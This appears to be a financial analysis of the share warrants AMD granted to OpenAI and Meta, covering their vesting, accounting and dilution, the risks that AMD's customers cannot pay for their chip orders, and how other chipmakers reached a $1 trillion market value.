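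A portion of the shares, called a tranche, vests when the customer's purchases and AMD's share price have both reached the required levels. The customer must then meet further technical and commercial conditions before it can exercise the warrant, meaning buy the shares. AMD hasn't published these conditions, and its announcement of the OpenAI deal described them only as milestones "required to enable AMD deployments at scale" (AMD, 2025).

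Chips that other companies buy for OpenAI or Meta also count. This matters because AI developers often rent computing power from cloud companies instead of owning it.

Buying all 160 million shares would cost OpenAI $1.6 million. It can also pay by giving up a few of the shares:

shares received = shares exercised × (market price − $0.01) ÷ market price

At $613.31 a share, OpenAI would give up about 2,600 of its 160 million shares. For this calculation, the market price is an average over the five trading days before exercise.

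OpenAI cannot vote the shares or receive dividends on them until it exercises the warrant. It can then sell them on the stock market, but it needs AMD's consent to sell them privately to anyone on a confidential list. Any shares it has not earned are canceled on October 5, 2030, or earlier if AMD ends the supply agreement because OpenAI breached it. Deliveries were due to begin in the second half of 2026, so OpenAI has a little over four years to buy six gigawatts, or about 1.4 gigawatts a year.

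### What passing $600 changed

AMD's shares passed $600, the last price target, on the same day that the company's market value passed $1 trillion. Insider Monkey's *AMD Crossed $600, So Does Meta Get 160 Million AMD Shares* discusses whether this gave Meta all its shares. It did not, because Meta also has to buy six gigawatts of GPUs to earn them all, and AMD had only just begun shipping the first gigawatt.

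It isn't certain that AMD has met the $600 target. AMD completely redacted Exhibits E (vesting) and F (exercise conditions) of OpenAI's warrant, which would explain how it measures the price, and redacted parts of Meta's warrant too. The test could require a single closing price of $600, an average over several weeks, or a price of $600 when the customer completes its purchases. The five-day average in the exercise formula has a different purpose, so it doesn't show which test applies. OpenAI's warrant also depends on "stock performance thresholds", which AMD lists separately from the price targets and does not explain.

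The method matters because AMD's shares later fell below $600, closing at $504.80 on October 30 and $466.84 on November 2, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Reports Record $13.38 Billion Quarter as Options Trade Nears Expiry* (2026). If one closing price is enough, AMD met the final target in September and the later fall doesn't matter. If the price has to be at $600 when the customer buys its sixth gigawatt, September's record has no effect on the warrants.

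### Has any portion vested?

No shares had vested or become exercisable by September 26, the end of AMD's third quarter, according to International Business Times' *The Deal With Meta & OpenAI Just Cost AMD $1.1 Billion* (2026), which cites AMD's quarterly filing. AMD's revenue makes it very unlikely that any had vested by early December either.

Estimates of the cost of Meta's six gigawatts of AMD GPUs vary widely. *AMD:s AI-avtal kostar över en miljard dollar* (Colliander, 2026) cites a Reuters figure of up to $60 billion over five years, while *Meta signs AI chips deal that could go up to $100 billion* (Chapman, 2026) reported that the agreement could be worth more than $100 billion. A gigawatt would therefore cost about $10 billion on the lower figure and $17 billion or more on the higher one. AMD's AI revenue for the whole fourth quarter is likely to be around $6 billion, from at least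 five large customers, which would not pay for a gigawatt even if it all came from one of them.

Chief financial officer Jean Hu said in November that dilution would begin only once the customers met their delivery and commercial conditions. AMD expects to give more details on the timing in 2027.

### What the warrants are worth

Since the holders pay almost nothing for the shares, each warrant's full value is close to 160 million times AMD's share price.

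| Date | Share price | One full warrant | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the OpenAI deal, October 2025 | about $165 | $26 billion | Meta's not yet issued |
| September 21, 2026, late morning | $613.31 | $98 billion | $196 billion |
| Highest close since then | $649.42 | $104 billion | $208 billion |
| December 3, 2026 | $490.43 | $78 billion | $157 billion |

These figures assume that the customers earn every share, so they are upper limits at each price. The October 2025 figure was especially hypothetical because the last portion could not vest until AMD's share price had more than tripled. The December figure is hypothetical for the same reason if AMD's price has to return to $600. A warrant that vests in full with the price at $600 would be worth $96 billion, which is a better guide than $26 billion to what AMD agreed to give away.

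### How much they would dilute other shareholders

AMD had 1,632 million shares outstanding at the end of June (AMD, 2026). If OpenAI and Meta exercised their warrants in full, they would add 320 million shares, an increase of 19.6%. The two companies would then own 16.4% of AMD's 1,952 million shares, with Meta owning about 8.2%. The 10% stake for Meta reported in headlines is its 160 million shares as a percentage of AMD's existing total.

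With the warrant shares included, AMD would be worth $1 trillion at a much lower price:

$1,000,000,000,000 ÷ 1,952,000,000 ≈ $512.30

Counting the warrant shares, AMD had already passed $1 trillion by June 30, when its shares reached $584.73. But AMD may never issue those shares, so $512 is the lowest reasonable threshold, not the usual one. AMD's own "diluted" count for the second quarter does not include them. It was only 27 million shares higher than the basic count, far fewer than either warrant covers.

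New shares reduce every other shareholder's portion of AMD's profits, including profits from products that OpenAI and Meta don't buy. In the third quarter, AMD earned $2.09 a share on a non-GAAP basis. With 320 million more shares and the same total profit, it would have earned about $1.75 a share.

### How the warrants enter AMD's accounts

The warrants affect AMD's profit under GAAP, the standard US accounting rules, in two ways. The first is by reducing revenue. When a company gives shares to a customer, the rules normally treat them as a discount on the goods. The company subtracts the shares' value on the date it granted them from its revenue as it delivers the goods. If that value were a hypothetical $18 billion, AMD would subtract $3 billion for each of the six gigawatts. The real value depends partly on how likely it seemed, when AMD signed the deal, that its shares would reach the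 price targets.

AMD's reported revenue from OpenAI and Meta should therefore be lower than the amounts it bills them. *The Chip-Tier Verdict* (2026), from the company-filings newsletter Filings Digest, argued that AMD protects its gross margin by giving shares instead of cutting prices. That is at best partly true, since deducting the warrants' value from revenue also reduces gross profit. But the deduction is based on their value at the start of the deal, so the later rise in AMD's share price doesn't increase it.

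AMD records that rise separately in its accounts, re-estimating the warrants' value every quarter, mainly from its share price. In the third quarter, as deliveries under the agreements began, this led to the first such charge, of $1,097 million, or 66 cents a share. AMD paid no cash. Its GAAP earnings were $1.46 a share, 63 cents below the non-GAAP figure, which excludes the charge. The charge was slightly larger than that gap, so AMD's other adjustments must have nearly canceled each other out.

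The $1.1 billion charge is far smaller than the growth in the warrants' value. If AMD's shares rose by $400 after it issued the warrants, the full 320 million shares gained $128 billion in value. The charge is smaller probably because AMD counts only the shares that correspond to chips it has already delivered. If so, with the same $400 rise, the charge covers about 2.7 million shares, less than 1% of the total.

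Later charges could then be much larger, because each delivery adds more shares to the calculation. Hu told analysts in November to expect the quarterly changes to grow, Colliander reported. The charges will also rise and fall with AMD's share price, so a higher share price will reduce the company's GAAP profit.

AMD's management said in November that these changes affect neither non-GAAP earnings nor free cash flow, according to Eastmoney. That is correct, and it is reasonable to separate a charge that depends on the share price from the results of selling chips. But shareholders still bear a cost, even though AMD pays no cash. An investor who divides AMD's current share price by its non-GAAP earnings misses this cost in both the earnings, which exclude the charge, and the share count, which excludes the warrant shares.

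### Is AMD paying customers to buy its chips?

Critics of the warrants argue that AMD is paying OpenAI and Meta to buy its chips. Filings Digest called the arrangement "vendor financing structured as equity". In vendor financing, a seller helps its customer pay, usually with a loan.

AMD's contract with OpenAI supports the first part of this criticism. In it, AMD described the warrant as a "material inducement" to sign the supply agreement and an incentive to make substantial purchases. The two companies also agreed to treat the warrant as a sales discount for tax purposes. AMD is paying for orders, as any company does when it offers a discount.

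AMD defends the warrants on the grounds that the customers get nothing unless they buy. AMD (2026) quoted Hu as saying that the performance-based structure "tightly aligns AMD and Meta around execution and long-term value creation". The terms support this, since a customer that stopped after half a gigawatt would earn no shares, and AMD gives away the later portions only if its share price reaches set targets, which benefits its other shareholders as well. Someone who bought AMD at $165 and held until $600 would have more than three and a half times their money, even with the warrants in place.

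The discount is conditional, but it could still be very large. At $600 a share, Meta would receive stock worth $96 billion for purchases of between $60 billion and somewhat over $100 billion. The stock could be worth nearly as much as Meta pays for the chips, or even more. An ordinary discount of that size would make no sense, but AMD's shareholders accepted this one because they would bear its full cost only if their own shares had become much more valuable.

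Such a large reward also makes the orders weaker evidence of demand. Suppose each gigawatt earns a sixth of the shares, about 26.7 million. At $600 those shares are worth $16 billion, roughly the price of the gigawatt. A customer close to earning them might buy chips it hardly needs. The actual division is in the redacted schedule, and if the last portion is larger than a sixth, the incentive to complete the final purchases is even stronger. The unpublished technical and commercial conditions may prevent such purchases, for instance by requiring the customer to use the chips.

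### Does the money go in a circle?

In the simplest kind of circular financing, a supplier invests cash in a customer, which spends it on the supplier's products. The supplier's sales go up, but part of the revenue is its own money coming back.

AMD gives OpenAI no cash, and OpenAI has to pay for the first gigawatt of chips before it earns any shares. After that, it could sell the shares it has earned and use the money to buy more chips. The cash would come from stock market investors, and the new shares would dilute AMD's other shareholders. The result would be much the same as if AMD had sold new shares itself and given OpenAI the proceeds.

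AMD's share price makes the deals circular in another way. Large orders make AMD look more valuable, which raises the value of the warrants and brings their price targets closer. AMD's shares rose more than 9% before the market opened on the day it announced the Meta deal, Chapman reported. Investors already knew about the warrant, so they evidently considered the orders worth more than the dilution. The process can also work in reverse. AMD's shares would have to rise 22% from their December 3 price to reach $600 again. If they fell much further, the price targets for the later portions of the warrants would look unattainable, and the customers would have less reason to keep buying just when AMD most needed the orders.

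AMD has invested cash in customers as well. In late October it agreed to put $1 billion into a sale of new Meta shares, after Nvidia had committed $3 billion (Dina, 2026, *AMD to invest $1bn in Meta as its Helios racks start running*). This is closer to simple circular financing, but $1 billion is less than 2% of even the lower estimate of Meta's purchases. AMD has also committed to invest in Anthropic, which received no warrant.

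Other chip companies have made similar deals. Colliander lists warrants that Cerebras gave OpenAI in return for a $20 billion commitment, and Google's right to buy $12.2 billion of Marvell's shares. These deals make it harder to judge demand for AI chips across the industry, because many of the largest orders come with an ownership stake.

### Are the deals good for AMD's shareholders?

AMD expects both deals to increase its non-GAAP earnings per share. A rough calculation supports this while the purchases last. With 320 million more shares, AMD would need about 19% more profit, or about $2.7 billion a year, to keep earnings per share at their third-quarter level. If OpenAI spends as much as the lower estimate for Meta, the two would spend $120 billion in total. At AMD's overall gross margin of 55%, that would produce $66 billion in gross profit, or about $13 billion a year over five years.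 Even with a lower margin on Helios, and after taxes and additional operating costs, the added profit would probably exceed $2.7 billion a year.

After the purchases end, OpenAI and Meta, or whoever bought their shares, would still own a sixth of AMD, which might by then be earning much more from CPUs and other customers. To be worthwhile in the long run, the deals have to bring AMD more than the orders themselves, such as better software, repeat business or other buyers who trust its GPUs because OpenAI and Meta use them.

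The warrants are at least as likely to be a sign of weakness as of strength. A company whose product customers already prefer has less need to give them a sixth of its shares, and when AMD signed the first deal, it had no rack-scale system on the market and a much smaller AI business than Nvidia. Filings Digest considered the warrants a sign of strength, arguing that companies accept this much dilution only in markets they are winning.

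Bob O'Donnell of the research firm Technalysis told Reuters that the incentives mattered for some of AMD's sales, but that pent-up demand for a serious alternative to Nvidia was more important. The best evidence for his view is that Microsoft and Oracle have installed Helios racks without receiving warrants, and that AMD's server CPU sales have grown rapidly without any such incentive. But AMD hasn't disclosed how many racks those two companies ordered, and its two largest announced GPU agreements are with OpenAI and Meta, which both received warrants.

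## Can AMD's customers pay for the chips they have ordered?

AMD's customers can probably pay for the chips they have firmly agreed to buy, because those orders are much smaller than the announced plans. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic plan to install up to 14 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs, but AMD has disclosed binding purchases of only 2 gigawatts. The rest depends on whether Meta is willing to keep spending and investors are willing to keep funding OpenAI and Anthropic. AMD also supports some customers' data centers with its own money and credit, so it could lose more than their orders if those customers failed.

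### The orders and how firm they are

| Customer | Announced size | Binding purchase disclosed | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | up to 6 gigawatts | first gigawatt | from the second half of 2026 |
| Meta | up to 6 gigawatts | first gigawatt | five years from the second half of 2026 |
| Anthropic | up to 2 gigawatts | none | first gigawatt from the first half of 2027 |
| Oracle | tens of thousands of GPUs | none | from 2026, with more in 2027 and later |
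| Microsoft | Helios racks "at scale" | none | not given |

AMD's filings on the OpenAI and Meta deals limit each customer's binding commitment to the first gigawatt. In its second-quarter report, AMD wrote only that each customer "intends to deploy" up to 6 gigawatts. A customer that stopped after one gigawatt would give up most of its warrant shares, but AMD has disclosed no other penalty.

The Anthropic agreement may be less firm. In its July announcement, AMD described a partnership to deploy up to 2 gigawatts but did not mention a binding purchase. Such a commitment could still exist. AMD had to file details of the OpenAI and Meta deals partly because it was issuing warrants to those companies, and it issued none to Anthropic.

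Oracle's order is much smaller than the other three. Wccftech reported that Oracle would deploy tens of thousands of MI450 GPUs. If each GPU needs 2.5 kilowatts, the figure Nvidia uses for its own data centers, 50,000 GPUs would need 0.125 gigawatts. AMD wrote only that Microsoft would use Helios racks on its Azure cloud to run advanced AI models, without giving the size of the order.

Adding up the announcements could count some chips twice. Su said that the Meta and OpenAI agreements do not overlap, according to MarketBeat. But OpenAI can meet its commitment through other companies that buy chips on its behalf, so racks in another company's cloud might count toward OpenAI's 6 gigawatts.

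### What the orders are worth

Su put the Meta deal at "double-digit billions" of dollars per gigawatt, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Spend Billions of Dollars on AMD Gear, Buy Stock* (2026). Press estimates of the whole deal imply a consistent figure of about $10 billion to $17 billion per gigawatt.

Su said in November 2025 that the OpenAI partnership could help AMD bring in over $100 billion in a few years, according to CRN's *AMD Notes ‘Sharp’ Sales Jump For CPUs And Instinct GPUs*. If all of that came from OpenAI's 6 gigawatts, each gigawatt would be worth about $17 billion, similar to the earlier upper figure. Each would be worth less if she was also counting sales to other customers that the deal might attract.

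These prices look plausible per chip. A gigawatt powers about 400,000 GPUs, so AMD would receive $25,000 to $42,500 for each GPU, including that GPU's share of the rack's CPUs and networking. AMD's data center GPUs sold for an average of about $18,600 in the second quarter, but those were an older model and the price did not include a rack.

| Amount of equipment | At $10 billion per gigawatt | At $17 billion per gigawatt |
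|---|---|---|
| 2 gigawatts (disclosed binding orders) | $20 billion | $34 billion |
| 3 gigawatts (planned for 2027) | $30 billion | $51 billion |
| 14 gigawatts (OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic in full) | $140 billion | $238 billion |

The plan for 2027 comes from AMD's November earnings call, where an analyst asked about roughly 3 gigawatts of deployments that year. Even the low estimate of $30 billion is about two thirds of the $45.5 billion in revenue AMD made from all its products over the previous four quarters. The calculation assumes that AMD delivers all 3 gigawatts within the year and that every customer pays about as much as Meta. It also ignores the deduction for the warrants.

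The disclosed binding orders cover at most two-thirds of the 2027 plan. The most likely way to reach 3 gigawatts is one gigawatt each for OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. Some of the OpenAI and Meta capacity will ship in 2026, so the disclosed orders probably cover less than two-thirds of the 2027 plan.

### Meta, Microsoft and Oracle

Meta and Microsoft are the safest of AMD's large customers because their advertising and software businesses are profitable. The full 6 gigawatts would cost Meta $12 billion to $20 billion a year over five years. Meta could stop well before reaching 6 gigawatts if its shareholders objected to the spending.

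AMD is only one of the suppliers Meta has to pay. Days before the AMD deal, Meta announced a long-term partnership with Nvidia that covers millions of chips, Chapman reported. If 2 million of those were GPUs that needed 2.5 kilowatts each, they would use 5 gigawatts, nearly as much as all the chips in Meta's agreement with AMD. Meta will also have to pay for buildings, electricity and the chips it designs itself.

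Meta's sale of new shares in October suggests that these plans are straining even Meta's income, since a company that could comfortably pay for its data centers from its profits would have less reason to issue shares. Meta may still have enough money for its first gigawatt, but the later ones depend more on the stock market than Meta's size would suggest.

Oracle's position is different because it buys much of its AI equipment to rent to other companies. If an AI developer stopped paying, Oracle would still owe money for the chips and the building. Microsoft faces the same risk with the equipment it rents out, though it can use spare chips for its own products. An order from a large cloud company may therefore depend on the finances of a much weaker customer.

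### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic have no large older business to pay for chips, and both have relied on outside investors. OpenAI's first gigawatt would cost $10 billion to $17 billion. To earn all its warrant shares, OpenAI would have to buy the other five gigawatts by October 2030, which would raise its average cost to between $14 billion and $24 billion a year. It also has to pay its other suppliers during those years.

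Renting chips instead of buying them makes an AI developer's first bill much smaller. Suppose a cloud company borrows $10 billion at 9% interest to buy a gigawatt of equipment, and repays the loan in five equal annual payments of about $2.6 billion. The developer could then use the chips for about $2.6 billion a year, plus the cost of electricity and the building and the cloud company's profit. AMD still receives the $10 billion when it delivers the equipment.

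The lender and the cloud company now carry the risk. If the developer left after two years, the cloud company would still owe $6.5 billion on chips that newer models had made less valuable. It would have to find another tenant quickly, probably at a lower rent. Lenders may therefore refuse to lend without a long contract from a tenant they trust or a guarantee from someone else.

Lenders' caution became a serious problem in 2026. SemiAnalysis' *How to Price a GPU Loan* (2026) reports that data center space limited the growth of AI computing in 2025, that chip production was the main limit by early 2026, and that financing was one of the biggest obstacles by the middle of the year. Difficulty getting loans matters more to AMD than to a supplier whose customers all pay from their own profits.

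Anthropic's order is small enough that AMD's own money could pay for a large part of it. AMD has committed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and the full amount would cover 29–50% of the estimated price of the first gigawatt. Anthropic can spend the money on anything, and it may not receive all of it, or may not receive it in time for the first deliveries. Still, this arrangement is much closer to circular financing than AMD's $1 billion investment in Meta.

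Anthropic can also turn to other suppliers. Its chief compute officer, Tom Brown, said in AMD's announcement that running on diverse hardware let the company match each kind of work to the right chips. Because Anthropic already uses several suppliers, it could cut its orders from AMD and keep growing, so AMD could lose an order even if Anthropic had plenty of money.

### AMD's support for its customers

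AMD has taken on some of the risk that lenders and landlords don't want. In February 2026, it backed a $300 million loan to the cloud company Crusoe, according to Reuters' *AMD to backstop $300 million Crusoe loan, The Information reports* (2026). Goldman Sachs lent Crusoe the money to buy AMD's chips, with the chips and related equipment as security. If Crusoe couldn't find customers for the chips, AMD would rent them itself, giving Crusoe money to repay the loan.

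AMD would record a sale at the start of such a deal and might have to pay rent on the same chips later. The loan itself is small, since $300 million would buy only 2–3% of a gigawatt. Nvidia has a similar program for small cloud companies. It guarantees them a minimum income from their GPUs and takes a share of anything they earn above that, SemiAnalysis reported.

AMD's larger commitments appear in its second-quarter report.

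| Commitment | Maximum amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantees of partners' data center leases | $4.1 billion | AMD generally pays if the partner defaults; leases run up to 15 years |
| Investments agreed after June | $5.0 billion | conditional, through fiscal 2028 |
| Data center leases signed after June | $9.5 billion | AMD pays rent for up to 16 years, starting in 2027 and 2028 |
| Data center and other property leases that had not begun by June | $4.5 billion | AMD pays rent for 6 to 11 years |

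The $5.0 billion of investments is probably the Anthropic commitment, which AMD announced less than four weeks after the quarter ended. AMD did not disclose who will use the buildings it is leasing, and it may need some for its own engineers. But it has also reserved computing capacity from cloud companies, which it expects to use or pass on to others. Renting capacity on AMD chips from a cloud company gives that company income from those chips, much as a guarantee would.

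AMD supports customers' data centers most clearly by guaranteeing their leases. A landlord that doubts a young cloud company can pay rent for 15 years may accept it as a tenant if AMD guarantees the lease. In return, AMD may receive warrants, presumably for shares in the cloud company. The guaranteed amount falls as the company pays its rent, and AMD described changes in the guarantees' value as immaterial to its accounts.

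AMD can afford this level of support. At the end of June it had $13.1 billion in cash and short-term investments, $3.3 billion in debt and an unused $5 billion credit line. Its operations brought in $5.3 billion in cash in the first half of the year. Even if every partner defaulted, AMD would owe the $4.1 billion as rent over many years, and it could look for new tenants.

The timing of a loss would hurt AMD more than its size, because partners are most likely to default when demand for AI computing is weak. AMD would then also be selling fewer chips, and its investments in customers would be losing value. The leases also last much longer than the chips stay competitive. AMD plans to replace its current GPU series in 2027, but it could still be guaranteeing rent on some of these buildings around 2040.

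### Delays to orders with funding

A customer with enough money still needs a finished building, a power connection, cooling and every rack component. A utility may take years to supply power to a large site, and local residents may oppose the data center or its power lines. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory can also stop AMD from finishing the GPUs, even when the building is ready.

Asked in November whether customers had the financing and land for the 2027 deployments, Su said that AMD had been planning with them and had "good visibility" into land and power. Kovar reported that AMD knew which data centers the GPUs would go to. This is evidence that the 2027 plan is more than a sales target, but none of the comments Kovar quoted explained how customers would pay.

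A delay can become a financing problem. If a cloud company borrows $10 billion at 9% and its chips sit idle for six months, it owes $450 million in interest before earning any rent. A sensible customer would ask AMD to deliver later instead. If half a gigawatt slipped from late 2027 into 2028, AMD's 2027 revenue would be $5 billion to $8.5 billion lower, even though the customer still wanted the chips.

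Long delays could also change what customers buy. OpenAI's first gigawatt has to be MI450-series GPUs, but by 2028 AMD's next series should be available. A customer whose building is late may prefer to wait for the newer chips, which would leave AMD with older ones to sell elsewhere.

### Would another buyer take the chips?

The optimistic view is that the current chip shortage protects AMD. In August AMD named nine Helios customers, including smaller cloud companies such as Vultr and TensorWave, and mentioned others. If OpenAI bought less, AMD could offer its chips to waiting customers. They might also be able to use OpenAI's unused data center space instead of building their own.

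This argument works well for small cancellations, but a whole gigawatt would be hard to replace, because it would take eight orders of 50,000 GPUs to make up for the lost 400,000. Meta's chips may be even harder to resell, because its first gigawatt uses a custom GPU that AMD designed for Meta's workloads. Other companies could perhaps run their models on it but might want a discount.

The pessimistic view is that AMD's customers could all cut back at once, because OpenAI, Anthropic and the smaller cloud companies need money from many of the same investors and lenders. If investors lost confidence in AI, developers would raise less money and rent less computing power, and cloud companies would then struggle to borrow for new chips. If one customer canceled its order, those on AMD's waiting list would have the same trouble paying. A chip shortage therefore offers AMD little protection, since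 the demand behind it depends on customers getting funding.

The example below assumes that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic each plan to take one gigawatt in 2027.

| What happens in 2027 | Gigawatts delivered | AMD's revenue from them |
|---|---|---|
| All three buy as planned | 3 | $30–51 billion |
| One withdraws, and other buyers take half of its chips | 2.5 | $25–43 billion |
| All three cut their purchases by half | 1.5 | $15–26 billion |

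The binding orders make the last case less likely in 2027, since OpenAI and Meta would have to break or renegotiate their contracts. But AMD might agree to a delay because it wants each of them to buy five more gigawatts. Either company could also fail to pay, despite its contract, if it didn't have the money.

AMD has less freedom to cut its own spending. At the end of June it had $30.3 billion of unconditional commitments, mainly for wafers, parts and cloud capacity, of which $17.4 billion was for the second half of 2026. Many of those supplies are for CPUs and PC chips, which AMD can sell to other customers. But AMD would face significant penalties for canceling the commitments, so if several large GPU customers cut back at once, it would still have to pay for much of what it had ordered for them.

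AMD's customers can probably pay for the chips planned for 2027. They already have their first Helios racks running, AMD knows where the next ones will go, and binding orders cover two of the three planned gigawatts. Payment is more doubtful for the 12 gigawatts beyond those orders. Most of that capacity would come in 2028 or later, and it depends on funding that OpenAI and Anthropic may not yet have raised.

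## How did the other chipmakers reach $1 trillion?

Six other chip companies reached $1 trillion before AMD, all by supplying AI data centers. Nvidia sells GPUs and complete systems, Broadcom sells networking and helps hyperscalers design their own chips, and TSMC manufactures chips for both. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron make memory, and a shortage raised memory prices, which pushed all three past $1 trillion in May 2026. All seven companies depend heavily on spending by the same few customers, so their valuations are much weaker evidence of demand than they would be if each company had different customers.

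### The seven companies

| Company | First passed $1 trillion | Later value | Main role in AI data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | May 30, 2023 | $5.48 trillion (September 21, 2026) | GPUs and complete systems |
| TSMC | July 8, 2024, on its US-listed shares | above $1 trillion in Taipei (July 2025) | Manufacturing other companies' chips |
| Broadcom | December 13, 2024 | $1.73 trillion (September 21, 2026) | Custom AI chips and networking |
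| Samsung | May 6, 2026 | $1.34 trillion (June 22, 2026) | Memory |
| Micron | May 26, 2026 | $1.18 trillion (September 21, 2026); below $1 trillion (mid-October) | Memory |
| SK hynix | May 27, 2026 | $1.35 trillion (June 22, 2026) | Memory |
| AMD | September 21, 2026 | $804.3 billion (December 3, 2026) | CPUs and GPUs |

The September values for Nvidia, Broadcom and Micron come from Lilly (2026), in *AMD Joins NVIDIA In Elite $1 Trillion Club*.

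Some of these dates depend on whether a company has to close above $1 trillion or only trade above it during the day. Nvidia was worth more than $1 trillion for part of May 30, 2023, but ended the day at around $990 billion, according to Axios' *Nvidia briefly joins the $1 trillion club* (2023). It first closed above $1 trillion on June 13, according to Statista.

TSMC has three possible dates for reaching $1 trillion because its shares trade in both the US and Taiwan. American investors buy depositary receipts (ADRs), certificates that represent shares in a foreign company. The price of TSMC's ADRs briefly implied a value of $1 trillion on July 8, 2024. Three days later, its ordinary shares in Taipei implied only T$28 trillion, or $861 billion at about 32.5 Taiwan dollars to the US dollar, according to The Star's *AI frenzy takes Taiwan's TSMC to record peak* (2024). McKenna's *TSMC joins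 $1 trillion club as Q3 earnings spark chip sector rally* (2024) reported that the value implied by the ADRs passed $1 trillion again on October 17, 2024, after strong quarterly results. The value implied by the Taipei shares first closed above $1 trillion in July 2025, according to Bloomberg's *TSMC’s Taiwan Stock Value Surpasses $1 Trillion Amid AI Frenzy* (2025).

For the South Korean companies, the value in won needed to reach $1 trillion depends on the exchange rate. When Samsung passed $1 trillion in early May, a dollar was worth about 1,456 won, the rate implied by Tuoi Tre News' *Samsung Electronics' market cap surpasses $1 trln* (2026). By June 22 it was worth about 1,541 won, according to the figures in Europe Sun's *AI boom lifts SK Hynix above Samsung in market value*, so a Korean company needed to be worth 6% more in won to reach $1 trillion. Both Samsung figures exclude its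 preferred shares, a separate class of stock.

Chipmakers that pass $1 trillion have often fallen back below it. TSMC slipped to $982 billion after first crossing the mark, BTW Media (2024) reported. Micron has fallen below $1 trillion at least twice, in July and October 2026, and AMD was below it in November and early December.

The word "chipmaker" fits these companies to different degrees. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom design chips and have other companies manufacture them, while TSMC manufactures chips that other companies design. The three memory companies do both. Broadcom also sells software, which brought in $21.5 billion of its $51.6 billion in revenue in fiscal 2024, according to Thurrott's *Broadcom Joins the $1 Trillion Club*. Samsung sells phones and televisions too, but its chip division earned 94% of its operating profit in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Deep Dive's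 *Samsung Joins Trillion-Dollar Market Cap Club On AI Chip Rally* (2026).

### Nvidia, Broadcom and TSMC

Nvidia reached $1 trillion first because it already sold the GPUs that AI developers wanted when the boom began. Fortune (2023) reported that on May 24, 2023, Nvidia published results far above expectations and forecast $11 billion in sales for the next quarter. Its market value passed $1 trillion six days later. Nvidia was worth about $350 billion at the start of that year, almost the same as AMD at the start of 2026.

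Broadcom helps large customers design custom AI chips and sells the networking chips that carry data between servers. Its AI revenue rose 220% to $12.2 billion in its 2024 fiscal year. That was still less than a quarter of its total revenue, so investors were paying largely for expected growth. The shares rose about 24% on December 13, 2024, the day after the results, and Broadcom closed with a market value of $1.05 trillion, according to Al Bawaba's *Chip producer Broadcom's market value rise above $1T* (2024). *Broadcom is now a $1 trillion company* (McKenna, 2024) also linked the rise to chief executive Hock Tan's comments on the future of the company's AI business.

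TSMC earns money whichever chip designer wins, because it makes chips for Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and even Intel, which has factories of its own. In October 2024, McKenna put TSMC's share of advanced chip manufacturing at roughly 90%. A hyperscaler that replaces Nvidia's GPUs with AMD's or with a custom chip from Broadcom will probably still be using chips made by TSMC. TSMC also has large customers outside AI, especially Apple, so it depends less on data centers than Nvidia does.

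### The memory shortage

Memory companies sell two main kinds of chip, DRAM and NAND. DRAM holds the data a processor is working on and loses it when the power goes off. NAND keeps data without power and is used for storage. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is stacked DRAM.

AI increased demand for HBM, which GPUs need, and at the same time for the ordinary DRAM and storage in the servers around them. HBM also takes more silicon per gigabyte than ordinary DRAM, so a factory that switches to HBM produces less memory overall. Micron closed Crucial, its consumer division, to concentrate on data centers, according to Lilly. By late May 2026, Micron had sold all the HBM it could make that year, according to Reuters' *Micron joins $1 trillion club as AI race powers memory chip boom* (2026). SK hynix, a key supplier to Nvidia, had done the same, according to Mealha's *Memory chip giants SK Hynix and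 Micron cross $1tn valuation* (2026).

The shortage soon raised prices well beyond HBM. The research firm TrendForce estimated third-quarter DRAM sales at $192.6 billion, more than 14 times AMD's total revenue in that quarter (Evertiq, *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering*, 2026).

| Company | DRAM revenue, third quarter of 2026 | Growth from the second quarter | Share of the market |
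|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | $72.8 billion | 19.4% | 37.8% |
| SK hynix | $55.3 billion | 43.4% | 28.7% |
| Micron | $39.8 billion | 10.4% | 20.6% |
| All suppliers | $192.6 billion | 24.5% | 100% |

This growth came mainly from higher contract prices for ordinary DRAM. North American cloud companies had signed multi-year supply agreements, then ordered more server memory beyond those agreements. Nanya, a much smaller company that makes older types of DRAM, increased its revenue by 59.9% in the quarter, faster than any of the three leaders. Its growth suggests that scarcity mattered more than technical leadership.

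SK hynix lost market share for a time because it specialized in HBM. In August, *DRAM price surge lifts Samsung and Micron as SK Hynix loses share* (Han, 2026) reported that Samsung and Micron were gaining more from the rise in ordinary memory prices. SK hynix recovered in the third quarter by sharply raising its prices for cloud customers.

### Why memory profits swing so much

Memory is close to a commodity. Ordinary server DRAM follows industry standards, so a buyer can usually replace one supplier's modules with another's, and suppliers compete mainly on price. Nvidia's GPUs are harder to replace because of the software written for them. HBM falls between the two, since its makers have to tailor and test it for each GPU.

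Supply also responds slowly, because a new memory factory takes years to build and equip. During a shortage, customers will pay far more for memory because a missing part can delay an entire server. High prices lead several suppliers to build factories at once. By the time the factories open, most of the cost is already spent, so each supplier has an incentive to keep them running, and prices fall.

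Memory makers' profits change much more than their prices do. Suppose a factory makes 100 million chips a year and costs $800 million a year to run, whatever the chips sell for.

| Price per chip | Revenue | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| $7 | $700 million | $100 million loss |
| $10 | $1,000 million | $200 million profit |
| $20 | $2,000 million | $1,200 million profit |

If a chip costs $8 to make, doubling its price from $10 to $20 multiplies the profit by six, while a 30% price cut causes a loss. Samsung's and SK hynix's profits rose in a similar way in 2026. Samsung's operating profit rose more than eightfold in the first quarter, to 57.2 trillion won (about $39 billion), according to GMX's *Samsung Electronics surpasses $1 trillion valuation amid AI chip boom* (2026). That was 43% of its revenue and more than it had earned in all of 2025. SK hynix's operating profit rose fivefold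 to 37.6 trillion won (about $25 billion), according to Al Jazeera's *South Korea’s SK Hynix enters exclusive $1 trillion club* (2026).

Chip designers' profits are steadier because they don't own the factories and can charge for what makes their products different. AMD expected its gross margin to fall by only one percentage point in the fourth quarter, even though memory prices were rising. Designers can still lose money on chips they order but cannot sell, as AMD did with its MI308.

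Because of this history, investors value a dollar of memory sales much less than a dollar of a chip designer's sales. The table compares each company's quarterly revenue around the time it passed $1 trillion.

| Company | Quarter | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | May–July 2023 (forecast) | $11 billion |
| Broadcom | August–October 2024 | $14.1 billion |
| Samsung | January–March 2026 | about $92 billion |
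| Micron | March–May 2026 | $41.5 billion |
| AMD | April–June 2026 | $11.5 billion |

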